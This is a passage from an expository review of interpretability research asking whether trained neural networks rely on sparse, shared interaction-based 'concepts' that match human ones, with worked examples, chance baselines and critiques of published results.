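# Do trained neural networks rely on a few shared concepts, and do these match human ones?

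## What it means for a network to encode a concept

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure. Training then sets the network's parameters, the numbers used in that arithmetic, of which there are often millions. Nobody writes down what the finished network should look for, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out what it does look for. One of the field's long-running questions is whether a trained network uses something like concepts, meaning a modest number of recurring patterns that a person could list and perhaps name, or whether its outputs come from many small influences that don't form such patterns.

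Li and Zhang (2023) concluded in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that well-trained networks usually encode concepts that are sparse (only a few matter for a given input), transferable (the same ones turn up on other inputs and in other networks) and discriminative (each tends to push the output consistently towards or away from a category). They added that these concepts partly match human intuition. The claim is hard to judge largely because "concept" has a narrow mathematical meaning in their work.

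### Scores and masked inputs

Take a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for each category. To explain one decision, researchers boil the output down to a single number, the network score. The usual choice is the log-odds of the correct category:

$$v(x) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 2.85 a probability of about 95%. For a language model, the next word takes the place of the category. Other researchers have used the plain probability or the training loss instead. This choice matters because two influences that add up on the log-odds scale don't add up on the probability scale.

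The next step is to cut the input into parts. The method needs the network's score for every combination of present and absent parts, and $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations, so using single pixels as parts would take too many runs. A 3D object in one of Li and Zhang's datasets consists of about 2,500 points. They grouped the points of each motorbike into nine parts (gas tank, seat, handle, light, two wheels and three sections of frame), which leaves 512 combinations. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divided images into 25 blocks and kept only the ten most active, because using all 25 would require over 33 million runs per image.

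A network has no input value that means "nothing here", so masking a part of the input means replacing it with a fixed neutral value, called its baseline value. For photographs and tables of data, Li and Zhang used the average over the dataset; for handwritten digits they used zero; for 3D objects they moved the points of the masked part to the centre of the object. In studies of language models, researchers replace a word's numerical code with a vector that is meant to carry no information. Researchers have to judge what counts as neutral, and Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, call the best choice of baseline an open problem and point out that the choice affects how many patterns a network appears to have.

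### Two things that go by the name of concept

The Shanghai group that includes Li and Zhang studies the network from outside, by masking parts of the input and measuring how the score changes. They look for sets of parts that have a joint effect on the score beyond the effects of the smaller sets within them, and call such a set an *interaction*. Ren and colleagues also call it a "concept", but warn in a footnote that this departs from earlier usage, and the group's vocabulary has since changed. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses "interaction primitives" and explicitly sets the cognitive questions aside.

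Most other interpretability research studies a network's internal activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as it processes an input. Researchers search these for *features*, which are units or directions that respond to some property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu, et al., 2026) traces this work back to the 1980s. Its examples include image networks whose early layers detect edges, and text networks with single neurons that track quotation marks or line length.

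"Feature" has no settled meaning either, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses. It can mean a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons), an entry in the list learned by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from that list), or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). All four are inside the network, and a researcher can intervene on them.

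Zhang and colleagues stress that the whole network encodes an interaction, rather than particular neurons. So evidence about one kind of concept doesn't necessarily apply to the other. A network could contain a neuron that responds to faces but that no later layer uses, and masking would then reveal no matching interaction. A strong interaction among eyes, nose and mouth could also arise from thousands of neurons, none of which responds specifically to faces.

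Neither kind is obviously a concept in the everyday sense. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) avoids the dispute by working from the roles concepts play. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats how features relate to human concepts as an open question.

### The interaction effect

Suppose that eyes alone raise a network's score by 0.5 and a mouth alone raises it by 0.3. If the two did nothing jointly, showing both would raise it by 0.8. Any surplus or shortfall belongs to the pair. The interaction effect extends this idea to sets of any size:

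$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

$S$ is the set of parts under study, and $|S|$ is the number of parts in it. $T$ runs over every subset of $S$, from the empty set up to $S$ itself, and $x_T$ is the input with the parts in $T$ left visible and all others masked. The score for $S$ enters with a plus sign, the scores for subsets one part smaller with a minus sign, those two parts smaller with a plus again, and so on down. For a pair this comes to

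$$I(\{a,b\}) = v(x_{\{a,b\}}) - v(x_{\{a\}}) - v(x_{\{b\}}) + v(x_\emptyset)$$

The economist John Harsanyi published this formula in a 1963 paper on bargaining. His version used players instead of input parts and a coalition's payoff instead of the score. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend.

Its best-known property is that the effects always add up to the network score. The reason is easiest to see by building the effects from the bottom. The effect of the empty set is the score with everything masked. The effect of a single part is whatever its appearance adds to that. A pair gets whatever remains of its score after subtracting the empty set's effect and those of its two members, and a triple gets whatever remains after subtracting all the smaller sets inside it. Each effect is an exact remainder, so nothing can be left over:

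$$v(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T) \quad \text{for every set } S$$

When $S$ contains all the parts, this is the score on the full input. For any other $S$, it is the score on a masked version. There are $2^n$ versions of the input and $2^n$ effects, so there is one free number for each score to be matched. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation as a Möbius transform, whose inverse turns the effects back into the scores. A short technical note, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023), adds that no other formula for the effects recovers the score on every masked version.

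Researchers call these AND interactions because each one enters the sum for a masked input only when all its parts are visible. Masking the nose removes every interaction that includes the nose and leaves the others unchanged. Li and Zhang give the example of "green hand", meaning a beginner, where masking either word removes the phrase's contribution.

A made-up face classifier with three input parts shows the arithmetic.

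| Parts left visible | Network score | Interaction effect of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| eyes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| nose | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| mouth | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| eyes, nose | 0.55 | 0 |
| eyes, mouth | 0.8 | 0 |
| nose, mouth | 0.35 | 0 |
| eyes, nose, mouth | 2.85 | 2.0 |

The score for each pair is the sum of its members' separate scores, so every pair has an effect of zero. With all three parts visible, the score is 2.85. The effect of the triple is therefore 2.85 − (0.55 + 0.8 + 0.35) + (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.3) − 0 = 2.0, and the seven effects add up to the score on the full face, 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.85.

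Researchers then discard the negligible effects, commonly by keeping an interaction as *salient* only if its size exceeds 5% of the largest effect on that input. The threshold here is 0.1, so three of the seven interactions pass: the triple, the eyes and the mouth. Those three alone give 2.80 instead of 2.85. They also approximate masked versions well, giving 0.5 instead of 0.55 when only the eyes and nose are visible.

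More familiar explanation methods give each part a single importance score, which here would hide how the parts interact. The Shapley value, a widely used score, amounts to sharing each interaction effect equally among the parts involved, a connection that Ren and colleagues credit to Harsanyi. It would give the eyes about 1.17, the mouth 0.97 and the nose 0.72. These scores don't show that the nose contributes almost nothing by itself and matters only in combination with other parts.

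The same example shows how much the results depend on the baseline value. Suppose the patch that covers the nose still looks a little like a nose, so that the score for eyes and mouth is 1.6 instead of 0.8, with every other score unchanged. The eyes-mouth pair then has an effect of 0.8, the triple's effect falls to 1.2, and four interactions pass the threshold, even though the network hasn't changed.

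### OR interactions and order

AND interactions can describe any pattern of scores, but they describe some patterns awkwardly. The technical note uses the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to signal a bad review. Suppose the score for a positive review is −2 if at least one of the two adjectives is visible and 0 if neither is, and the other words have no effect. The AND formula then gives −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair, to cancel the double counting. Describing this pattern therefore takes three interactions, and the +2 makes the two complaints together look like praise.

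An OR interaction handles the case in one step. Its effect is present when at least one of its parts is visible, and it disappears only when all of them are masked:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_{N \setminus T}) \quad \text{for non-empty } S$$

$N$ is the set of all parts, and $N \setminus T$ is every part not in $T$. The calculation is the same as before, except that it starts from the full input and masks parts instead of revealing them. For the film review, it gives only one OR interaction, with a value of −2. Lou and colleagues interpret OR interactions as redundant evidence, where one word can stand in for another.

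Since a real network may well contain both kinds, researchers split its score into an AND share and an OR share. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes the usual method. For each masked version of the input, each share starts as half the score, and an adjustable amount moves from one share to the other. A search then finds the amounts that minimize the total size of all the effects. Li and Zhang's technical note also allows a small error on each version, for instance up to 5% of the gap between the scores on the full input and the fully masked input.

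Any split reproduces the scores exactly, so the search can choose among many splits, and it favors those that give short lists. Some of the sparsity that researchers report after such a search therefore comes from the search itself. The search can't account for all of it, because it must also match the scores on every masked version and will fail to find a short list where none exists. Allowing OR interactions also roughly doubles the number of candidates, from 1,024 to 2,048 for an input with ten parts.

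The *order* of an interaction is the number of parts in it. Even a single part counts as an interaction, so the eyes alone have order 1, and the full triple has order 3. Order is a rough measure of complexity. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of an interaction of order 100, which would vanish if any one of its hundred parts were masked. They regard such a fragile pattern as a likely sign of overfitting, where a network has learned accidental features of its training examples.

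### Why adding up proves nothing by itself

This arithmetic works for any network, even an untrained one. If we replaced the scores in the face table with dice rolls and recomputed the effects, they would still add up to the score for the full input and for every masked version. Ren and colleagues presented the exact match on all $2^n$ versions as a guarantee that interactions capture the network's logic, but $2^n$ effects can match any function exactly.

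Li and Zhang raise this objection themselves, and it is the reason for their 2023 study. They write that the interaction effect might be "just a mathematical transformation". They propose four properties that interactions should have if they are concepts the network has learned, and that the formula alone doesn't guarantee.

One is *sparsity*, meaning that a handful of interactions should account for the score on a given input, with the rest close to zero. Arbitrary functions don't behave this way. If the scores were independent random numbers, the effects would be spread over all the sets and would tend to be largest for the largest sets, because the effect of a set of $k$ parts is calculated by adding and subtracting $2^k$ of those numbers.

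Li and Zhang put more weight on *transfer across inputs*. If the eyes, nose and mouth form a salient interaction in one photograph of a face, they should also do so in other photographs of faces. This comparison requires parts that correspond across inputs, so they marked the same nine regions on every face and the same nine components on every motorbike.

Interactions should also *transfer across models*, meaning that networks trained separately for the same task should learn many of the same ones. The view from outside makes this easier to check, because "eyes, nose and mouth" refers to the same regions of the photograph for any network, while the neurons of two networks don't line up with each other.

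The remaining property is *discrimination power*. An interaction should push the score in the same direction for every input of a given category where it is salient. An interaction that raised the score for half of the faces and lowered it for the other half would be of little use for understanding what the network treats as a face.

Learned concepts ought to meet these four requirements, and a network could fail any of them, but meeting them doesn't make something a concept. Suppose every motorbike picture in a training set carried the same two-part watermark. A network trained on those pictures might come to depend on the two halves appearing together. That interaction would have nothing to do with motorbikes, but it could still pass all four tests by being one of very few, recurring on every motorbike picture, turning up in other networks trained on the same pictures and always pushing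 towards "motorbike".

The four tests don't measure whether people would recognise the interactions, since no person takes part in them. Li and Zhang rely on examples for their claim about human intuition. In one, a network judges whether the sentence "It's just not very smart" is positive. The pair "not, smart" has an effect of −0.77, which makes immediate sense. The triple "just, very, smart" has an effect of +0.84, but it is harder to say what idea it might represent.

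When people choose the input parts, such as the nose, mouth and cheeks of a face, any combination of those parts will sound familiar. Li and Zhang partly addressed this by letting an algorithm cut the photographs into patches. They still found salient interactions that they describe as "half face" and "two eyes", but those descriptions are their own. Zhang and colleagues have since written that the phrases a language model picks up may differ from human intuition, and that AND and OR interactions aren't the only way to represent what a network does. The 2023 study didn't include an experiment to test whether people with no stake in the method would see the same concepts.

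## The four tests applied to trained networks

Li and Zhang ran their four tests on six public datasets. Two are tables of numbers. Each row of the tic-tac-toe table is a finished game, and the task is to predict whether X won. Each row of the wifi table lists the strengths of several wireless signals, and the task is to predict where in a building someone recorded them. Three datasets contain images, and the tasks are to tell whether a handwritten digit from MNIST is a three, whether a face from CelebA has eyeglasses, and whether a photograph from CUB shows a bird or a piece of background. The sixth dataset is ShapeNet, the collection of 3D objects that includes the motorbikes.

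Li and Zhang used small, standard networks. For the tables, these were plain five-layer networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, plus a variant with shortcuts between layers. For the images, they used LeNet, AlexNet and several versions of VGG and ResNet, all of which scan a picture with small learned filters. For the 3D objects, they used PointNet and PointNet++. Accuracy ranged from 95.67% for AlexNet on the birds to 100% for the tic-tac-toe networks and most of the digit networks. So "well-trained" in their conclusion means nearly perfect on an easy task, and every image task was a yes-or-no question.

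For images and 3D objects, someone had to mark the input parts by hand, 8 to 10 per object, which kept the samples small: 100 motorbikes, 100 threes, 50 faces with eyeglasses and 20 birds. A face has nine parts (forehead, two eyes, nose, two cheeks, mouth, chin and hair) and a bird has eight. The parts cover only the object, so Li and Zhang computed each effect with the background at many strengths, from fully neutral to fully visible, and took the average.

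Li and Zhang tested transfer across inputs and discrimination power on only one category per dataset, such as faces with eyeglasses but not faces without them. The tic-tac-toe category was even narrower, containing only boards on which X had filled the middle row, one of the eight ways X can win.

### How many interactions matter

To test sparsity, Li and Zhang divided every effect on an input by the largest one, sorted the results, and averaged the sorted curves over the inputs. The curves drop steeply and then stay close to zero. At the 5% threshold, an input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions. Nine parts can form 512 possible sets, so this is between 4% and 16% of them.

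Whether this counts as few depends on the comparison. With nine parts, if the scores were independent normal noise, roughly 70% of the sets, or about 360, would clear the 5% threshold. If each part instead added a fixed amount to the score, there would be at most nine salient interactions. Trained networks are much closer to the additive case. That rules out noise, but a short list of salient interactions could also come from a network whose score is very simple.

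Other measurements give similar counts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, found that 80 to 95% of effects were almost zero in networks trained on census records, television news, digits and small photographs. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), which studies how deleting some of a network's parameters changes it, gives a typical maximum of 5,000 interactions for 100 inputs, or 50 per input. Ren, Gao and colleagues report averages between 29 and 54 out of 1,024 for four networks.

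The number of salient interactions varied widely around those averages. For one of the four, a small language model called OPT-1.3B, the mean was 28.7 and the standard deviation 52.4, so some sentences must have had far more salient interactions than the mean. Ren, Gao and colleagues also used a threshold of 5% of the largest effect for the language models but 10% for a simple network trained on tabular data. A 5% threshold would have given the simple network more salient interactions.

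In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues published new counts for larger networks. They tested four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using one photograph per category. They also tested a PointNet on the motorbikes and a range of language models on 100 sentences. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input. Including OR interactions, there were 2,048 candidate interactions for each ten-part image or sentence and 1,024 for each nine-part motorbike.

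This range is almost the same as the 20 to 80 reported in 2023, but the two studies used different rules for counting interactions. In 2023, Li and Zhang counted an interaction as salient if its effect exceeded 5% of the largest effect on that input. Under that rule, one dominant interaction can raise the threshold enough to exclude many moderate ones. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed threshold for each model, equal to 2% of the average change in score between the fully masked and the complete input. They also fitted the effects with a procedure that favours short lists of interactions, while Li and Zhang describe the search for OR interactions as an optional refinement. Neither study reports how its count would change under the other's rules.

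For the ImageNet figures, Zhang and colleagues masked blocks in the output of an early layer rather than in the photograph. They chose ten blocks to mask and left the other 15 visible in every version, even the one that counts as fully masked. The figures therefore describe how the ten blocks combine while much of the picture is still visible, and they leave out any interaction among the other 15.

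### How well a short list reproduces the scores

A short list of interactions is useful only if it accounts for the network's behaviour. To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input and added one constant to correct the average. They then compared the resulting sums with the network's real scores on every masked version of the input. The sums reproduced 99.7% of the variation in the scores ($R^2$ = 0.997 ± 0.002 across models), so the typical error was about 5% of the spread in the scores.

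They computed $R^2$ on the same masked inputs to which they had fitted the effects, so it measures compression rather than prediction on new inputs. An input with ten parts has 1,024 masked versions, and 100 effects plus a constant reproduce nearly all the variation in their scores. Arbitrary scores don't compress this well, so the result isn't trivial. But 100 is more than the 10.2 to 79.1 interactions that counted as salient on average, so the $R^2$ of 0.997 comes from a longer list than the one in the sparsity result. A good fit on one photograph also doesn't show that the same list would work for another.

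### The same interactions on other inputs

Li and Zhang tested transfer across inputs by building what they call a concept dictionary. They listed the salient interactions for each input in a category, counted how many inputs each interaction appeared on, and put the $k$ most frequent into a dictionary $D_k$. Then they calculated how much of each input's own list the dictionary contained:

$$\rho(k) = \text{average over inputs of } \frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}$$

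Here $\Omega_x$ is the list of salient interactions for input $x$. If a face has 40 salient interactions and 30 of them are in the dictionary, its coverage is 75%.

Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions covered more than 60 to 80% of the salient ones, depending on the dataset and network. For this test, Li and Zhang raised the threshold for salience from 5% to 10% of the largest effect. When they repeated the test at 5% in an appendix, the same coverage took dictionaries of 40 to 150 interactions. The finding holds at both thresholds, but 150 is 29% of all the interactions possible among nine parts, which is rather large for a dictionary of shared concepts.

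The newer figures come from the same kinds of input, 50 faces with eyeglasses and 100 motorbikes, each with the same nine parts. Zhang and colleagues found that a dictionary of 100 entries covered 83.0% of the salient interactions that a ResNet-50 used on the faces, and 68.7% of those that a PointNet used on the motorbikes. This replicates the method more than it extends it. They didn't run this test on their ImageNet photographs, where a result would have been more informative about harder tasks.

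Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that sparsity implies transfer across inputs, because a network with different interactions for every input would have to encode an enormous number of them. This argument is weak when inputs have only nine parts, since there are at most 512 possible interactions. Fifty faces with 40 salient interactions each give 2,000 in total, so each possible interaction must appear on about four faces on average, whatever the network has learned. The useful measure is therefore how much more often interactions recur than they would by chance.

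### The same interactions in other networks

Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks trained for the same task. They gave both networks the same input and calculated what share of the first network's salient interactions also appeared among the second's. Some pairs had the same design and differed only in their random starting values, while others had different designs. The overlap ranged from 0.5 to 0.95 and rose as they raised the salience threshold for the first network. Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 0.05.

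They give exact figures for two pairs of networks trained to recognise threes.

| Threshold for the first network (share of its largest effect) | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, two VGG-13 networks | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Overlap, two VGG-16 networks | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Some of the rise occurs because the threshold for the second network stayed at 5% throughout. An interaction at 6% of the largest effect in one network falls below the threshold in the other if it is only slightly weaker there, while one at 30% would have to be six times weaker. The right-hand columns therefore show that the strongest interactions in one network are rarely negligible in the other, but not that both networks have the same strongest interactions. Testing that would require raising both thresholds together.

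Only the left-hand column compares like with like. An overlap of about 0.6 between two lists of equal length means that about 43% of the distinct interactions across the two lists appear on both. The overlap was slightly higher, at 0.66 and 0.62, when Li and Zhang used adversarial training, in which a network also trains on inputs altered slightly to fool it. The measure also ignores direction, so the same set would count as shared even if it raised the score in one network and lowered it in the other.

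Zhang and colleagues have since run a stricter comparison. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, into two halves and trained one VGG-16 on each. They counted an interaction as shared only if it was salient in both networks and had the same sign in both, and they weighted each interaction by the size of its effect. The networks shared 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative ones. The shared proportion fell from above 70% for single parts to 32.75% for sets of six.

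These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 0.56 and 0.61, because the task, training data and measure all changed. Still, most of the interaction effect in the first network didn't carry over to the second. The 0.95 at the top of the 2023 range comes from digit networks at the most favourable threshold, so it would be a poor guide to what two networks share on a harder problem.

### How much would match by chance

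Li and Zhang's random baseline of less than 0.05 makes nearly any overlap look impressive. They drew their random sets from all $2^n$ possibilities. The expected overlap between two such sets is the size of the second set divided by the number of possibilities, so two random sets of 40 out of 512 overlap by about 8% on average.

Real lists may not spread over all 512 sets, though. Suppose both networks mainly use combinations of one to three parts. Nine parts give 9 single parts, 36 pairs and 84 triples, for a total of 129 sets. Two random lists of 40 of these sets overlap by 31% on average, even if the networks have nothing else in common.

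The dictionary's coverage depends even more on the pool. A random dictionary of 100 sets covers 20% of a list drawn from all 512 sets, but 78% of a list drawn from the 129 small ones. Li and Zhang instead chose the most frequent interactions, and measured coverage on the same inputs they had used to count the frequencies. This raises coverage even when the lists are random, because some sets will be frequent by luck. If each of 50 faces had its own random list of 40 sets, the 100 most frequent sets would cover about 34% of an average list drawn from the full pool and about 84% of one drawn from the small pool.

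| Quantity | Reported in 2023 | By chance, any of the 512 sets | By chance, only sets of one to three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of two lists (40 entries each for the chance figures) | 56% and 61%, VGG pairs at 5% | 8% | 31% |
| Coverage by 100 random entries | | 20% | 78% |
| Coverage by the 100 most frequent entries, 50 inputs | more than 60 to 80%, with 30 to 100 entries | 34% | 84% |

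The overlap between networks exceeds chance in both comparisons, by a factor of more than ten in the easier one and two in the harder one. The dictionary result is less secure. A dictionary of 30 entries that covers 60% of the lists is well above chance in either pool, but a dictionary of 100 that covers 80% would be unremarkable if the lists contained only small sets.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the lists also contained larger sets. Zhou and colleagues, also using the 5% threshold, counted more salient interactions of middle order than of low or high order. And a nine-part input has only 129 sets of three or fewer parts, so if it needs a dictionary of 150 to reach 80% coverage, its lists must include sets of four or more. The 20% and 34% are therefore probably closer to the truth than the 78% and 84%, but how close depends on the mix of orders in each network, which the published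 figures don't give for these lists.

The 2026 coverage figures are harder to explain by chance, because counting OR interactions doubles the number of candidates. A random dictionary of 100 would cover, on average, 10% of a list drawn from all 1,024 candidates, and 39% of a list drawn from those with one to three parts. Choosing the most frequent entries would raise the 39% to about half for lists of 40. The reported coverage is far above that for faces (83.0%) and clearly above it for motorbikes (68.7%).

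An order-matched baseline would do away with the guessing about pools. For each pair of networks, one would draw random lists with the same number of single parts, pairs, triples and so on as the real lists have. If the first list has $a_k$ interactions of order $k$ and the second has $b_k$, the expected share of the first list that also appears on the second is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k} \frac{a_k\, b_k}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

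where $L$ is the length of the first list and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets with $k$ parts. Take two lists of 40 that each contain 7 single parts, 15 pairs and 18 triples. They would overlap by 39% on average. Two lists with 3 single parts, 8 pairs, 12 triples, 12 sets of four and 5 sets of five would overlap by only 15%.

Such a baseline would show whether two networks combine the same parts or only the same number of parts. It would also show this for one network given two inputs. The calculation uses lists the researchers already have and requires no new training.

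Small interactions are more likely than large ones to recur by chance, but they also seem to recur more for real reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that the average effects of low-order interactions were more similar between training and test inputs than those of high-order ones. In Li and Zhang's VGG-16 for digits, sensitivity to small adversarial changes in the input rose from 0.81 for single parts to 14.89 for sets of six. Without matching interactions by order, we can't tell chance recurrence from real recurrence.

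Even with this baseline, two networks could share many interactions merely because they agree about which single parts matter. Eyeglasses sit on the eyes and nose, so any competent network will respond strongly to those parts, and many sets that contain them may pass the threshold in both networks. Random lists that match both the orders and how often each part appears would control for this.

### Which way an interaction pushes

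The remaining test asks whether an interaction has a consistent direction. For a set $S$, Li and Zhang counted the inputs in the category on which $S$ was salient and raised the score ($m^+$) and those on which it was salient and lowered the score ($m^-$). Discrimination power is the larger count as a share of the total:

$$\beta(S) = \frac{\max(m^+, m^-)}{m^+ + m^-}$$

An interaction that raised the score on 36 faces and lowered it on 4 has a discrimination power of 0.9. Li and Zhang averaged this power over all interactions, giving more weight to those that appeared on more inputs. The average was usually above 0.8.

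Because of the weighting, the average equals the share of all salient appearances in which an interaction pushed in its usual direction. That share was more than four in five.

The lowest possible score is 0.5, because the larger of two counts is at least half of their total. Rare interactions tend to score higher by chance. An interaction that is salient on only one input scores 1, because it has only one sign. If the signs were decided by fair coin flips, the average score would be 0.75 for interactions salient on two inputs, 0.62 for ten inputs and 0.56 for 50.

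Weighting by frequency reduces the amount that chance adds to the score but doesn't eliminate it. With 50 faces, random lists of 40 interactions out of 512, and random signs, the weighted average would be about 0.70. If the interactions recurred much more often, as the dictionary results suggest, chance would give a value closer to 0.6. Values above 0.8 are better than either, but the improvement is much smaller than it would seem if chance gave zero. Li and Zhang also plotted discrimination power separately for rare and frequent interactions, and the results for frequent interactions are the ones to trust.

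Despite its name, "discrimination power" does not measure how well an interaction separates categories, because Li and Zhang calculated it within one category. Suppose the two cheeks together raise the eyeglasses score by 0.4 on every face with glasses. That interaction has a discrimination power of 1. But if the cheeks also raise the score by 0.4 on faces without glasses, the interaction does not help tell the two groups apart. To show that interactions separate categories, one would have to compare their effects on inputs inside and outside a category, for instance by checking how well the size of a single effect predicts whether a face has glasses.

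The measure also rates an interaction that consistently counts against the correct class as highly as one that consistently counts for it. In PointNet, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame counted towards "motorbike" in all five examples that Li and Zhang display. The combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually counted against it, even though every object in the sample was a motorbike.

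Some of these steady negative effects may be corrections for double counting, like the one needed for "boring" and "disappointing" in the film review. Such a correction appears on every input with the same redundancy. In these cases, the consistent negative sign shows that the network has two parts that overlap as evidence, not that their combination is evidence for another category.

### What the hand-drawn parts contribute

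Because a person drew the parts, the method can report only combinations of things that people already have names for. If a network relied on the left half of the nose and a strip of cheek, the method would still report that it used "nose" and "cheek".

The choice of parts affects the numbers as well as the names. Suppose that a set $A$ of small pieces becomes one part, $a$. Every interaction that involved any of those pieces now counts towards $a$. For a set $T$ of other parts, the new effect is

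$$I(\{a\} \cup T) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq B \subseteq A} I(B \cup T)$$

Merging thousands of pixels into nine parts adds together a huge number of finer interactions, and many of them may cancel. For example, if the left half of the nose has a joint effect of +1 with the mouth, the right half has one of −1, and the three together have no additional joint effect, the effect of "nose and mouth" is zero. The list of interactions between parts can therefore be short even when the network's behaviour at a finer scale is far from sparse.

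Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, state that there is no universally accepted way to divide an input into parts, and they examine how the choice affects importance scores. One analyst might treat "raining" as a single part and another might split it into "rain" and "-ing", and the score for the whole word generally won't equal the sum of the scores for its pieces. They trace the mismatch to interactions that include some of the pieces but not all of them. Where such interactions are strong, the network isn't treating the group as a unit. They propose three measures of how closely a group functions as a unit and test them on text, images and the game of Go. Applied to Li and Zhang's nine facial regions, these measures could show whether the network treats "nose" as a unit or only the annotator does.

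Li and Zhang tested two ResNets trained to detect eyeglasses, using an algorithm to cut the images into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The interactions were still sparse, so the sparsity doesn't depend on human annotation, at least for patches of that size. The 2026 results are further evidence of this, because the ImageNet blocks were cut on a regular grid regardless of what the picture showed.

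Superpixels provide much less evidence about transfer across inputs. The algorithm divides each photograph differently, so a patch on one face has no counterpart on the next, and researchers cannot build a dictionary. Li and Zhang show a selection of interactions that they describe as transferable, but they judge this by eye. The 2023 and 2026 coverage figures both rely on parts marked by hand. A fixed grid over photographs of aligned faces would allow the same calculation without an annotator.

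Overlap between networks doesn't have this problem, because both networks receive the same photograph with the same patches. Li and Zhang could have calculated this overlap for their two ResNets on superpixels, but they show only the sorted effects and example pictures there. The comparison of two VGG-16 networks trained on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet comes closer to an answer, because Zhang and colleagues use grid blocks rather than named parts for such images. The two networks still overlapped, but at lower rates of 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

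The results also depend on the extraction method. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) compares the original formula with a newer procedure on the same networks and finds that the newer one yields sparser and more widely shared interactions. A figure such as "60% shared" therefore depends on both the network and how researchers divide the input, mask it and fit the effects.

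## Controlled experiments: when shared concepts fail to appear

The results of the four tests may have arisen either because networks learn recurring patterns or because masking the same nine parts of similar objects gives similar lists whatever a network has learned. A controlled experiment can distinguish these explanations by removing what there was to learn while keeping the parts, the formula and the network design the same. If the tests detect learning, their results should then get worse. Li and Zhang ran three experiments along these lines, and the same group later followed networks through training from their random starting values.

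### Wrong labels and noisy inputs

Two of the experiments used the wifi table and the plain five-layer network. In one, Li and Zhang gave random labels to a portion of the training rows and trained a new network, then repeated this with other portions. A row with a random label has little in common with the other rows with that label, so the network has to memorise it individually. Li and Zhang therefore expected more interactions that appear on only one row.

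They found that when many labels were random, a dictionary of a given size usually covered far fewer of the network's salient interactions, and discrimination power also fell. They plotted the results as curves but didn't give figures for the decline.

In the other experiment they left the labels alone and mixed noise into every input:

$$x' = (1-\delta)\,x + \delta\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original row, rescaled so that each signal has variance 1, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with the same variance. A $\delta$ of 0 leaves the row unchanged, 0.5 makes the noise as strong as the signal, and 1 leaves only noise. Discrimination power fell as $\delta$ rose, and transfer across inputs was usually low for networks trained on noisy rows.

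The label experiment is the better evidence of the two because it doesn't change the inputs. Noisy inputs can reduce transfer without changing what the network has learned, if the rows used to measure the interactions are noisy too. Giving noisy rows to a network trained on clean ones would show how large this effect is.

Even the label experiment has a second possible explanation. Memorising might push a network towards interactions among more parts. There are many more medium-sized sets of parts than small ones, so a dictionary of the same size would cover a smaller share of them by chance.

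Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN*, found a shift of this kind in image networks. They trained networks on digits and small photographs, a few of them deliberately mislabelled, and the networks used interactions of much higher order on the mislabelled images than on the others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose to mislabel the images that a network trained on the correct labels was least confident about. These images were already unusual before their labels were changed, which may account for part of the difference.

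Li and Zhang conclude more broadly that noisy data and data that is too difficult are essentially the same for a network. If they are right, the near-perfect accuracy of their own networks is important, because a network that had only half learned a harder task might share few interactions across inputs even if the data contained plenty of patterns.

### A task with a shortcut

For the third experiment, Li and Zhang kept the patterns in the data but made them unnecessary. They coloured the birds blue and the pieces of background red, so that colour alone was enough to tell them apart. They trained three standard image networks on these pictures and on the originals, and measured how much of the salient interaction strength came from larger sets:

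$$\kappa = \text{average over inputs of } \frac{\sum_{S \in \Omega_x,\ |S| > 2} |I(S)|}{\sum_{S \in \Omega_x} |I(S)|}$$

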